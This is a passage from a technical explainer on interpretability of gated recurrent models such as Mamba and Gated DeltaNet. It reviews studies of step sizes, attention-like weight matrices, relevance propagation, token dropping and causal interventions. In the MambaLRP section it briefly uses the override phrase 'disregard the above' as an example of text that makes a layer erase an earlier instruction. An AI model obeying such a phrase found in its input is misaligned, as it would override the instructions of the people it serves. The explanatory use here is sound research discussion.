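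In another test, they trained only the identified experts, which contain 0.5 billion of OLMoE's 6.9 billion parameters. The model then gave 90.5% exact matches on the contradictory passages, compared with 88.3% when they trained all of it. But an earlier method that chooses experts with the original router reached 91.4%, and the two methods differed by at most 1.5 percentage points on the other four question sets. The success of this training is therefore weak evidence that the identified experts have a special role.

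These experts probably have other roles too. Training them on the contradictory passages lowered OLMoE's score on general exam questions from 50.5% to 43.6%, although training any part of a model on a narrow task can cause such a loss. A more direct test would be to switch off the same experts and ask the model questions without a passage. If the experts only help the model use supplied text, its answers should hardly change.

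## Does Mamba's step size show which tokens matter?

A very small step size is good evidence that a Mamba layer stored little of a token. A large one is harder to interpret, because it makes the layer both write the token and erase older memory, and either effect may be the useful one. A token's effect on later output also depends on the signals B and C and on the step sizes of later tokens. Researchers can combine all of these into one exact weight, but in a test on long videos even that weight was a poor guide to which tokens the model needed.

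### One number for writing and forgetting

A large step size Δ is meant to indicate a token worth storing, and a small one a token to ignore. If this reading is right, a heat map of Δ would highlight the tokens that matter.

A separator between two unrelated documents and a name that appears for the first time can look the same on the heat map. The layer should clear its memory at the separator, which takes a large Δ even though the separator has no content worth storing. The name may also get a large Δ, because the layer has to store it.

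The full model can distinguish them using B, which scales what the layer writes without affecting what it forgets. In a memory entry with $A = -1$, suppose the separator has Δ = 3 and B = 0.01. The layer keeps $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$ of the old memory and adds 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 times the separator's value. If a name has Δ = 0.1 and B = 5, the layer keeps 90% of the old memory and adds 0.5 times the name's value. The name's multiplier is about 17 times as large as the separator's, even though its Δ is 30 times smaller.

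A given Δ doesn't correspond to a single rate of forgetting either. By default, the entries of $A$ in a channel start training at −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 entries, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the slowest-fading state entry and 20% of the fastest. Each channel can also have its own Δ, so "the step size of a token" is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of channels.

### What B, C and the output gate add

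Content in the layer's memory affects the output only if the layer later reads it. At each position $i$, the vector $C_i$ determines how much of each memory entry goes into the output. An earlier token $j$ contributes strongly if its $B_j$ put content into the same entries that $C_i$ reads. The dot product of $C_i$ and $B_j$ measures this match, much as attention compares a query with a key. If the match is near 0, the token has almost no effect at position $i$, however large its Δ was. If the match is negative, the token's value enters the output with its sign reversed.

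The separate output gate then multiplies the result and can remove nearly all of it. The gate depends on the token at the reading position, so it may block an earlier token's contribution at one position and let it through at another.

A Mamba block uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few tokens before it. This mixture is the input to the memory, and the block also computes Δ, B and C from it. A large Δ at "York" might therefore depend partly on the "New" before it.

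### Unrolling the memory into an attention-like matrix

Ali and colleagues combined these signals by unrolling Mamba's recurrence, as Levy and colleagues had done for the LSTM. With an empty memory at the start, the first three states of one channel are:

$$h_1 = \bar{B}_1x_1$$
$$h_2 = \bar{A}_2\bar{B}_1x_1 + \bar{B}_2x_2$$
$$h_3 = \bar{A}_3\bar{A}_2\bar{B}_1x_1 + \bar{A}_3\bar{B}_2x_2 + \bar{B}_3x_3$$

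The output at position $i$ is $C_ih_i$, which is a weighted sum of all the tokens so far:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{i,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\Big)\bar{B}_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ form a matrix with one row for each output position and one column for each input token, like the attention matrix of a transformer. For a channel with a single memory entry, and with $\bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A)$ and $\bar{B} = \Delta B$, the weight becomes

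$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i\,B_j\,\Delta_j\,\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big).$$

A token's own step size $\Delta_j$ increases its weight. The step sizes of all later tokens reduce it, because $A$ is negative.

Suppose $A = -1$, B and C are always 1, and three tokens have step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 2. At the third position, the first token's weight is $1 \times e^{-(0.1+2)} \approx 0.12$. If the third token's step size were 0.1 instead of 2, the first token's weight would be $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, even though nothing about the first token, including its Δ, would have changed.

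These weights differ from attention weights in ways that affect their interpretation. They can be negative, they don't have to sum to 1, and the weight linking two tokens depends on every token between them. A transformer instead scores each pair separately before the softmax.

### Thousands of matrices in one layer

A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head. In Mamba, every memory entry of every channel has its own matrix, and a channel's $\alpha$ is the sum of its entries' matrices. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model, Vision-Mamba-Tiny, which has 384 channels per layer, with a transformer of similar size that has 3 heads. If each channel has 16 memory entries, one Mamba layer contains 6,144 matrices, compared with 3 in the transformer layer.

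All the channels in a layer share the same $B$ and $C$, so their matrices differ only because of $\Delta$ and $A$. There are still far too many matrices to inspect, so Ali and colleagues average them over the channels. If a token has a weight of 0.6 in one channel and −0.6 in another, the average is 0, the same as for a token with no weight in either. Averaging also hides which channels forget quickly and which slowly, and it gives every channel equal importance, even if a channel's values are so small that its weights hardly matter.

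They adapted attention rollout to follow influence through several layers. The method adds 1 to each token's weight on itself, to represent the connection that carries the token past the layer unchanged, and then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Another version, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies the averaged matrix by a gradient that measures how the block's output affects the score of the predicted class. This includes the output gate, which the matrices leave out.

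### Do the heat maps find what the model uses?

Ali and colleagues tested these methods on image classifiers. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of each image, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels, and averaged the classifiers' accuracy over these amounts. If a heat map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when they are blacked out last. They also tested how well the heat map separated the main object from the background.

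| Heat map | Model | Accuracy, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the matrices | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6 |
| Average of the matrices | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.8 |
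| With gradients | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| With gradients | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |

Mamba's heat maps clearly contain information about what the classifier uses, since the order of removal changes its accuracy by 17 to 23 points. A heat map with no such information should show no difference on average. Comparing the two models in a single column is less reliable. Mamba usually had lower accuracy in both orders, so, as Ali and colleagues point out, it may simply be more sensitive to black patches. The difference between the two orders partly corrects for this. With rollout, that difference is about 23 points for both models, but with gradients it is 33 points for the transformer and 23 for Mamba.

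The last column measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate heat map would highlight the water and get a low score.

The maps also depend on position. On average across the test set, the patches closest in the sequence to the classification token (the position from which the model reads its answer) influenced it most. Accumulated forgetting would produce this pattern regardless of what the patches show.

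### Tracing relevance through Mamba

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues used on LSTMs, traces the output score backwards instead of reading weights. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Mamba called MambaLRP. Treating the recurrence's coefficients $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ as fixed numbers makes the memory update linear, so the recurrence causes no difficulty. Products such as the output gate times the layer's output do, because passing a product's full relevance to both factors would double the total at every gate. MambaLRP therefore assigns all the relevance to the content and none to the gate, like the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs.

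Like that rule, the method also misses any effect a token has through $\bar{A}$, because it treats $\bar{A}$ as a constant. Suppose a phrase such as "disregard the above" produces a large Δ that erases an earlier instruction. The erasure changes the answer, but the phrase gets no credit for it.

Stefani and colleagues compared heat maps from three kinds of image classifier with recordings of where people looked. Twenty-five non-experts viewed images of birds, one radiologist read chest X-rays, and 20 people viewed faces. The first number in each cell of the table measures how much the heat map and the gaze map overlap, from 0 to 1. The second is their correlation, which shows whether the heat map is strongest where people looked most. The convolutional network's heat maps come from Score-CAM, a standard method.

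| Images | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision Mamba with MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.82 / −0.01 |
| Faces | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

On X-rays, Mamba had the highest overlap but no correlation. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its maps find the right region but not how important each part is. However, if the radiologist had looked at most of the image, an almost even map would also have high overlap and no correlation. Suppose four regions received 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of the radiologist's gaze, and a heat map gave them 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%. The overlap would be 0.99 and the correlation 0, although the map doesn't single out any region. Comparing the gaze maps with a completely even map would show how much of the 0.82 overlap is due to the radiologist's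 gaze being spread out.

The Mamba model also classified only 63.6% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. When Stefani and colleagues trained the transformer with most of its weights frozen, its overlap with the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but its accuracy fell to 73.8%. A model can therefore match human gaze more closely while classifying less accurately, so similarity to human gaze is weak evidence that a heat map is faithful.

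### Step size as a score for dropping tokens

Δ also has a more practical use as a score for deciding which tokens a model can skip. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) used it to help Mamba process texts longer than its training texts. They trained a small model to find a passkey hidden in texts of about 2,000 tokens, then plotted its attention-like matrices for texts of 16,000 tokens. In a layer that normally connects distant tokens, the weights on the early tokens had almost vanished by the end of the longer texts.

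The exponential in the weight explains this. Suppose $A = -1$ and a text has 2,000 tokens with a step size of 0.002 and 14,000 with a step size of 0.001. The step sizes add up to 4 + 14 = 18, so only $e^{-18}$, or about 0.0000015%, of the first token's stored value survives to the end. Without the 14,000 tokens, the sum is 4 and about 1.8% survives. Each of those 14,000 tokens shrinks the stored value by only about 0.1%, but together they shrink it by a factor of about 1.2 million.

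Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore average each token's Δ over all channels and let only the highest-scoring tokens into the memory. They do this only in the layers with the longest reach, and keep fewer tokens in the deeper ones. Their models could then handle much longer texts without further training. But dropping tokens by any rule would reduce the sum, so this success alone doesn't show that Δ identifies the tokens that matter.

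Comparisons with other scores are more informative. *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks image patches by average Δ, leaves the top group unchanged, and merges each patch in the bottom group with the most similar patch in the middle group. The paper compares this method with four existing ones on a model that classifies 80.5% of images correctly when it processes every patch.

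| Method | Accuracy with 20% less computation | Accuracy with 30% less computation |
|---|---|---|
| EViT (similarity to the classification token) | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| HSA (designed for Mamba image models) | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| PuMer (designed for transformers) | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| UTR (designed for Mamba language models) | 77.3 | 75.0 |
| Average Δ with merging | 78.8 | 77.7 |

All five methods put the remaining patches back in their original order, which matters a great deal for Mamba. They differ in how they group and merge patches, not only in how they score them, so Δ may not account for the whole advantage. HSA was also designed to be followed by retraining, which this comparison didn't include. Ma and colleagues report that Δ also worked better than B or C as the score within their own method.

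Both methods rely mainly on small values of Δ, where the intended interpretation is most reliable. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ contains $\Delta_j$ as a factor, so a token with a step size near 0 contributes little to the memory unless B and C are unusually large. This applies only within one layer, because the token's vector still passes to the next layer, where its step size may be large. A large Δ does not guarantee a large contribution, because the match between B and C can still be 0.

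### The exact weight as a worse guide

Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, found that the attention-like weight was a worse score for choosing tokens than one that left out part of it, even though the full weight includes everything that determines how a stored token affects a layer's output.

Their main model, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA system that answers questions about videos, has 28 Mamba layers and 6 attention layers. Each frame becomes 144 tokens, so a 256-frame video becomes 36,864 tokens, followed by about a hundred tokens of text. Keeping about 25% of the video tokens, averaged across the layers, cut the time before the model starts to answer from 4.65 seconds to about 1.2 seconds.

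To choose the tokens, they divided Mamba's weight for a video token $j$ and a text token $t$ into two parts:

$$w_{t,j} = \underbrace{\Big(\prod_{u=j+1}^{t}\bar{A}_u\Big)}_{\text{decay}}\;\underbrace{\Delta_j\,B_j\cdot C_t}_{\text{content match}}$$

One score used the size of the whole product. The other used only the content match, averaged over the text tokens. The content match still includes the token's own Δ, which sets how strongly the token is written, but not the forgetting caused by later tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions about long videos, with no retraining. The model scored 62.0 when it used all the tokens.

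| Layers that select tokens | Exact weight | Content match only |
|---|---|---|
| 6 attention and 7 Mamba layers | 54.3 | 61.9 |
| 6 attention and 14 Mamba layers | 53.9 | 61.5 |
| All attention and Mamba layers | 60.6 | 62.0 |

Accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points with the exact weight but by no more than 0.5 with the content match. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to decay, which in some layers gives early video tokens almost no weight, however relevant they are.

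Suppose a layer keeps 99% of its memory at each token. A token from 1,000 tokens ago, only about seven frames earlier, has a decay factor of $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. If that token shows exactly what the question asks about and has a content match of 5, its exact weight is about 0.0002. A nearly irrelevant token from 10 tokens ago, with a content match of 0.1, has an exact weight of $0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.09$. The nearly irrelevant token therefore gets about 400 times the weight of the relevant one, although its content match is only one-fiftieth as large.

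The exact weight is accurate for its own layer but can mislead about the whole model. If an early token has faded from a layer's memory, it has almost no effect on that layer's output through that memory. But the model has other layers, including some whose memory fades slowly and six that use attention and can draw on any token that hasn't been discarded. Discarding a token because it has faded from one layer's memory also removes it from every later layer.

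The loss in the last row may be much smaller because decay is weaker in deeper layers, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Another possible explanation is that the runs in that row discarded tokens more gradually, keeping most of them through the first few layers, while the other runs cut them to about a third almost at once. The comparison within each row is fair because only the score changes, but it doesn't show how well Δ would have done alone, since both scores combine it with B and C.

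### Changing rankings and discarded tokens

A token's rank also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues compared the rankings of consecutive layers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Mamba hybrid, τ was around 0.5 or lower through most of the network. A τ of 0.5 means that a quarter of all token pairs change order from one layer to the next. In Qwen3-VL, a transformer used for comparison, the rankings were also unstable at first but became stable after about a third of the layers.

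Accuracy fell by 2.3 points when only the first Mamba layer was used to choose which quarter of the tokens to keep, but it didn't fall when all the layers were used. A heat map from a single layer, whether of Δ or of the content match, may likewise highlight tokens that the next layer ranks much lower.

A discarded token can still affect the answer, because earlier Mamba layers have already mixed its content into the vectors of later tokens. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues ran each model on a full video and selected the most important tokens at a certain layer. They then ran the model again with only those tokens from the start, and compared the tokens' hidden states at that layer in the two runs. If the other tokens had not affected the selected ones, the hidden states would be nearly the same.

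With the equivalent of 32 out of 256 frames kept, the hidden states about 40% of the way through each network differed by an average angle of 45° in the hybrid and 22° in the transformer. Attention also mixes tokens, so some difference is normal in both models. The larger angle is consistent with the hybrid absorbing more from the discarded tokens, but it doesn't show how much of their content the model could still use. The models also differ in more than their Mamba layers.

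Stronger support comes from briefly training each model with only 25% of the tokens. The hybrid's accuracy rose from 62.0 to 63.3, while the transformer's fell from 62.5 to 58.7. The tokens that a hybrid keeps are therefore not the same as the tokens its answer depends on.

### Weight that collects on the first token

Decay gives more weight to recent tokens, but some deep Mamba layers give more to the first token. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed the attention-like matrices of the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. In early layers, the weights were spread over many tokens. With depth they concentrated on the first token, which received most of the weight in the last layers. The team confirmed the trend with a score based on 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer.

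Transformers have a similar pattern, called an attention sink. BERT similarly puts large weights on its separator token, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that these weights had little effect because they multiplied short vectors. Nguyen and colleagues' score measures weights, not effects, so the first token could also contribute much less to Falcon-Mamba's predictions than its weight suggests.

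The first token can keep a large weight over a long text only if the layer forgets very slowly in many channels or later tokens' C matches the first token's B extremely well. This is compatible with the video results, where early tokens lost their weight only in some layers. Both biases depend on a token's position in the text, and neither is evidence that its content is relevant.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat depth as continuous time and follow each token's vector, scaled to length 1, as it moves through the network. No earlier tokens influence the first token, but it passes some of its content to every later token. Under simplifying assumptions, including the same parameters at every depth and the same step size in all channels, they prove that the other tokens' vectors move towards the first token's vector or its exact opposite from almost all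 starting points.

If that happened completely, the step size could no longer measure importance. Δ is a function of the token's vector, so it could take only two values, one for tokens whose vectors point the same way as the first token's and one for those whose vectors point the opposite way. Real models have different parameters in every layer, and the proof doesn't show how close they come to this limit. But to the extent that token vectors grow alike with depth, we can learn less about individual words from differences in Δ within a late layer.

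As with forget gates, a token's weight or step size should therefore be compared with what is normal for its layer, but here the comparison should also account for its position in the text. In a late layer of Falcon-Mamba, a large weight on the first token may be normal, while a much smaller weight on a word in the middle of the text may be unusually high.

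## Do Mamba's gates cause its answers?

Mamba's gates do cause its answers in at least one task. When a Mamba model looks up a phone number in a long list, changing the step sizes of the number's ten digits can make the model almost always right or almost always wrong. The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In one experiment, removing the token-to-token variation in chosen step sizes hardly changed the model's predictions.

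### A phone book with the name given first

State-space models tend to do worse than transformers at looking things up in a long text. The usual explanation, given in the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me*, is that a state-space model's memory has a fixed size. If the text is a phone book and the name to look up comes after it, the model must already have stored every entry.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed this difficulty in *Beyond State Capacity* by naming a person first, then listing the entries and asking for that person's number. The model can ignore the other entries and keep only ten digits, and a single layer of the models they tested has a memory of 1,048,576 values. Storage should therefore not be the problem, but the model still has to protect the digits from the rest of the list, which can run to more than 6,000 tokens.

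They tested two Mamba-2 models: an 8-billion-parameter general language model from NVIDIA, and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba that groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one step size. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, even with the name first.

Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This adds at most two tokens to the prompt, but more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long lists and helped Codestral Mamba too. The marker didn't change the size of the memory, so the model must have had room for many of the numbers it got wrong.

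To find where the unmarked lookups failed, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to read the right profession from each layer's memory. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the prompt marked the entry. This suggests that with unmarked prompts, the model mainly has trouble getting the answer into memory and keeping it there, rather than reading it out at the end.

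### Copying and scaling step sizes

With the marker, the step sizes also differed more clearly between the right digits and the other digits, and did so in earlier layers. This is only a correlation, so Yarden and colleagues intervened on the step sizes of the ten right digits, using lists of 150 entries for the NVIDIA model and 400 for Codestral Mamba.

1. **Copying from marked to unmarked.** They ran both versions of a prompt, then ran the unmarked one again with the ten digits' step sizes from the marked run. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompts.
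2. **Copying from unmarked to marked.** Accuracy fell to the level of the unmarked prompts, even though the marker was still in the text.
3. **Scaling.** They multiplied the ten digits' step sizes in the unmarked run by a constant. With factors above 1, accuracy became nearly perfect. With factors below 1, it could fall almost to zero.

The first result is the most informative, because damage alone is unlikely to raise accuracy to the level reached with a helpful hint in the prompt. But the change is larger than "ten tokens" suggests. The NVIDIA model has 56 layers with 128 heads each, so ten tokens have 71,680 step sizes.

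The low accuracy after scaling down is less surprising. A step size near zero keeps a digit out of the layer's memory, so the model is unlikely to be able to recite it.

These experiments show that the step sizes can determine whether the model finds the number, but the number itself depends on the digits they multiply. The researchers also chose which tokens to change using the position of the right answer, which the model normally has to find. A useful further test would scale the digits of a wrong entry. If the model then gave that entry's number, its step sizes could override the name in the question. Otherwise, the model must also use the name when it reads from memory.

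### Does scaling push the step sizes too far?

Multiplying a step size can produce a value the head would never compute from any text. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) avoid this in *The Key Handoff* by patching in only values that the same model computed on a matched prompt.

The copying experiment meets this standard fairly well. Each copied step size came from the same model reading the same digits, with only one word added to the prompt. The combination is still slightly artificial because the copied step sizes multiply content from the other run. Scaled step sizes don't come from such a run, so scaling shows what the rest of the network can do with a strongly written number, but not how the model normally writes one. Comparing the scaled step sizes with the largest ones the same heads produce on ordinary text would show how far outside the normal range they are.

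Scaling also changes two things at once, because a larger step size both writes a digit more strongly and erases more of the digits before it. Suppose each digit has a step size of 0.05, and we multiply it by 5. The table shows the first digit's weight in memory after the model has read all ten digits, for a head that forgets quickly and a head that forgets slowly.

| Head | Original weight | Weight after scaling |
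|---|---|---|
| Fast, $A = -1$ | $0.05 \times e^{-0.45} \approx 0.032$ | $0.25 \times e^{-2.25} \approx 0.026$ |
| Slow, $A = -0.1$ | $0.05 \times e^{-0.045} \approx 0.048$ | $0.25 \times e^{-0.225} \approx 0.200$ |

In the fast head, the later digits erase so much that the first digit ends up slightly weaker than before. In the slow head, the first digit becomes four times as strong. The accuracy gain therefore probably comes from heads that forget slowly, and the same factor can help in one head and hurt in another.

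### Relevance reaches the step sizes late

Even if larger step sizes on the right digits would solve the task, the model may fail to produce them because a layer computes a token's step sizes from that token's own vector. A digit's vector at first contains nothing about the name in the question, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier. Previous layers have to bring that information to the digit before the step size can depend on it.

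Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes. At the last digit of each entry, they trained linear probes on the token's vector in each layer to distinguish the right entry from the others. The probes could do this within one or two layers when the marker was present, but their performance levelled off only after nearly ten layers when it was absent.

They then trained the same kind of probe on the 128 step sizes of each layer. Relevance first appeared in the step sizes at about the same depth as in the token's vector, but it took roughly ten more layers to become clear. This happened with and without the marker, so both delays affect the unmarked prompts.

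The second delay can occur even though a step size is a simple function of the token's vector. A probe learns whichever weighted sum of the vector's 4,096 numbers best identifies the right entry, but the layer computes step sizes from only 128 fixed sums, which it learned for predicting text. The vector can therefore encode relevance in a form that those sums don't capture, just as a router's scores don't capture most of a hidden state.

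To find which layers mattered, they copied the marked run's step sizes into the first layer of the unmarked run, then into the first two layers, and so on. Most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In some of these, the probes could identify the right entry from the token's vector but not reliably from the step sizes. Copying the digits' entire vectors instead of their step sizes improved accuracy in a similar pattern, which suggests that Δ, rather than B or C, was the main obstacle there.

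A small step size is therefore weak evidence that a Mamba model has not identified a token as relevant. The token's vector may already encode its relevance, and a later layer may use that information.

Yarden and colleagues suggest that the delay may come from training, which mostly rewards focusing on nearby words, or from computing each step size from a single token's vector. Not every gated recurrent model fails at such lists. In *Recurrent Models*, mahnerak reports that RecurrentGemma-9B, which also has attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens, gave exact answers 86.66% of the time on name-first lists with hundreds of entries.

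### Heads that matter more than their step sizes

A phone number is an unusual prediction target because nothing else in the text helps predict its digits. In ordinary text, many words contribute to each prediction, so changing a few step sizes may have less effect.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* tested this on Wikipedia text. It selected heads whose step sizes were especially large at the marker that begins a text. In Mamba-1, the original version, it selected channels, where each channel has its own step size. It then made three changes and measured how much worse each made the model at predicting the first eight tokens after the marker. The table gives the increase in prediction error in nats. An increase of 1 nat means the right token became about 2.7 times less likely, on a geometric average.

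| Model | Step-size signal set to zero | Step size held at its median | Output suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130 million parameters | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

Mamba-2's predictions clearly depended on the selected heads, but hardly at all on the variation in their step sizes. The contrast was even greater when the larger Mamba-2 model predicted line breaks. Changing the step sizes raised the error by 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 7.32 nats, making the right token about 1,500 times less likely.

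The first column doesn't compare the two versions fairly. In Mamba-1, the experiment set the whole step size to zero, so nothing entered memory. In Mamba-2, it removed only the part that depends on the token and left a learned constant in place. The median column compares them more fairly. There, the effect was modest in Mamba-1 as well, although its results for line breaks were less consistent.

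The same Mamba-2 heads were essential for finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. The 2.7-billion-parameter model normally succeeded in all 30 trials, but it failed in all 30 when the researchers suppressed those heads' output. It still succeeded in all 30 when they suppressed the same number of other heads with large step sizes. Choosing heads by their large step sizes at the start of a text had therefore picked out important ones, but this test suppressed the heads' whole output, so it doesn't show that their step sizes controlled the search.

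These results are compatible with the phone-book study. Yarden and colleagues changed every head's step size at the only tokens that contained the answer, while this study changed a small share of the heads and mostly scored predictions that the model could make from other evidence. The model's memory also holds little to protect or erase at the beginning of a text. The two studies suggest that a step size matters most when the answer depends on storing one particular token.

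### Following a fact through Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) was an early study of how Mamba recalls facts learned in training, such as who owns a company. It replaced internal values in one run with values from another and found strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Transformers have a similar pattern.

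Bau Lab's study also inserted false facts by changing one weight matrix at a time. Changing the matrix that produces a block's output worked best. Changing the matrix that computes the output gate had unpredictable effects after layer 30, so a gate whose value is easy to read is not necessarily a good place to change what the model recalls.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested connections between tokens by setting the attention-like weight from one token to another to zero in nine consecutive layers. They used 672 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the connection from the subject ("Beats Music" in this example) to the last token in the later middle layers made the right answer much less likely in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

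This weight combines Δ, B and C, so removing it shows that the connection matters but not which of the three is responsible. Endy and colleagues came closer by separating features according to how fast they decay. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. They sorted the features by $A$, which is the same for every token. What reaches the end of the prompt therefore depends partly on $A$, which a heat map of step sizes leaves out.

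One of their results shows that knockouts can be hard to interpret. When they removed the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They could not explain this. Evidently, a connection can suppress a correct answer, or removing it can put the network into an unusual state that happens to favour that answer.

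### Separate gates for forgetting and writing

Many newer hybrid models use Gated DeltaNet layers instead of Mamba layers. These keep a memory matrix $S$ that stores values $v$ under keys $k$, and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) gives the update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the whole memory the layer keeps, and the write gate $\beta_t$ sets how far the layer replaces the value stored under the current key. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the key has length 1, the value under that key changes from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta_t v_t$. For example, if $\alpha_t = 0.9$, $\beta_t = 0.5$, the old value is 10 and the new one is 4, the result is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5, and values under unrelated keys shrink by 10%.

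A Gated DeltaNet layer can therefore write strongly without erasing everything else, which a single step size doesn't allow. The phone-book experiment would be more informative on this layer, because researchers could scale the write gate alone and see whether stronger writing is enough. The write gate still controls both erasing the old value and writing the new one, but *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the two. *MDN* (2026) describes how Kimi Linear gives each channel its own forget gate, so a single number no longer summarizes how much a token makes the layer forget.

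Both of Gated DeltaNet's gates depend on the token's vector in the current layer, according to the equations in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (2026). Information about the token's relevance could therefore reach these gates only in later layers too, but the phone-book study tested only Mamba-2.

There is good evidence that these forget gates affect a model's behaviour. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, multiplied every forgetting rate in Qwen3.5 models by the same factor κ, which turns each gate $\alpha$ into $\alpha^\kappa$. With κ = 2, a constant gate of 0.99 becomes about 0.98, and a stored value loses half its strength in about 34 tokens instead of 69. This changed only 768 numbers in the largest model they tested, which has 9 billion parameters.

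On 200 maths problems, doubling the forgetting rates shortened the models' written reasoning by 12% to 23%, and halving them lengthened it by 32% to 55%. Because the two changes had opposite effects, general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Faster forgetting raised the smallest model's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.0%, mostly because more answers finished within the length limit. Among finished answers, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.0%.

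Mia and Amini don't know why forgetting affects the length of reasoning. They also changed the gates for every token in the same way, so the result doesn't show that a low gate at a particular word explains why the model stopped there.

A gate can respond to the right tokens even when the model relies little on what the gate controls. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) added a mechanism to Gated DeltaNet that corrects how a layer reads its memory, and a gate that sets the correction's strength. The gate averaged about 0.29 on ordinary text and 0.40 where the model had to retrieve something. But switching the mechanism off in the trained model changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on finding a passkey and 1.6 on retrieving other numbers and codes.

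*DeltaTrace* (2026) traces credit for an answer back through the forget and write gates as well as the stored content. It could therefore credit a phrase for making the model erase an earlier instruction, which methods that treat gates as fixed numbers cannot do.

### When attention does the looking up

Most large models with gated memory now also have attention layers, which may take over the kind of lookup that the phone-book study examined. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.5 and in Falcon-H1, which uses Mamba (*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). They let each model read a text, then kept only attention's store of earlier tokens or only the recurrent memory.

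With attention's store alone, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items, and with the recurrent memory alone they got none right. But when the text told them which language to answer in, the recurrent memory alone preserved 70% to 80% of their accuracy at following that instruction, while attention's store alone preserved only about 1%.

Deleting one store could disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined attention's store from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text, in the language requested in the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) similarly found that in Qwen3.5, attention contributes more to retrieval and the recurrent layers contribute more to predicting ordinary text. In these hybrids, the recurrent gates may therefore explain the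 language of an answer better than the fact it contains.

Recurrent layers can still affect which fact a hybrid gives. Kale and colleagues used short stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They installed memories from a second story in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The second story had two versions, which differed only in whether Alice was in the garden or the kitchen. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, the kitchen version made "kitchen" 2.7 times more likely relative to "garden", although the model's first choice usually stayed the same.

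The intervention changed what the memory contained but not the question or the vector entering these layers. The same reading step can therefore favour a different answer when the stored content differs, which gate values alone would not reveal. Kale and colleagues found this effect in four of seven hybrids. NVIDIA derived one of the four, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, from the larger Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which didn't show the effect. Evidence about one hybrid's recurrent layers may therefore not apply even to a closely related model.

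## Can training make routing easier to interpret?

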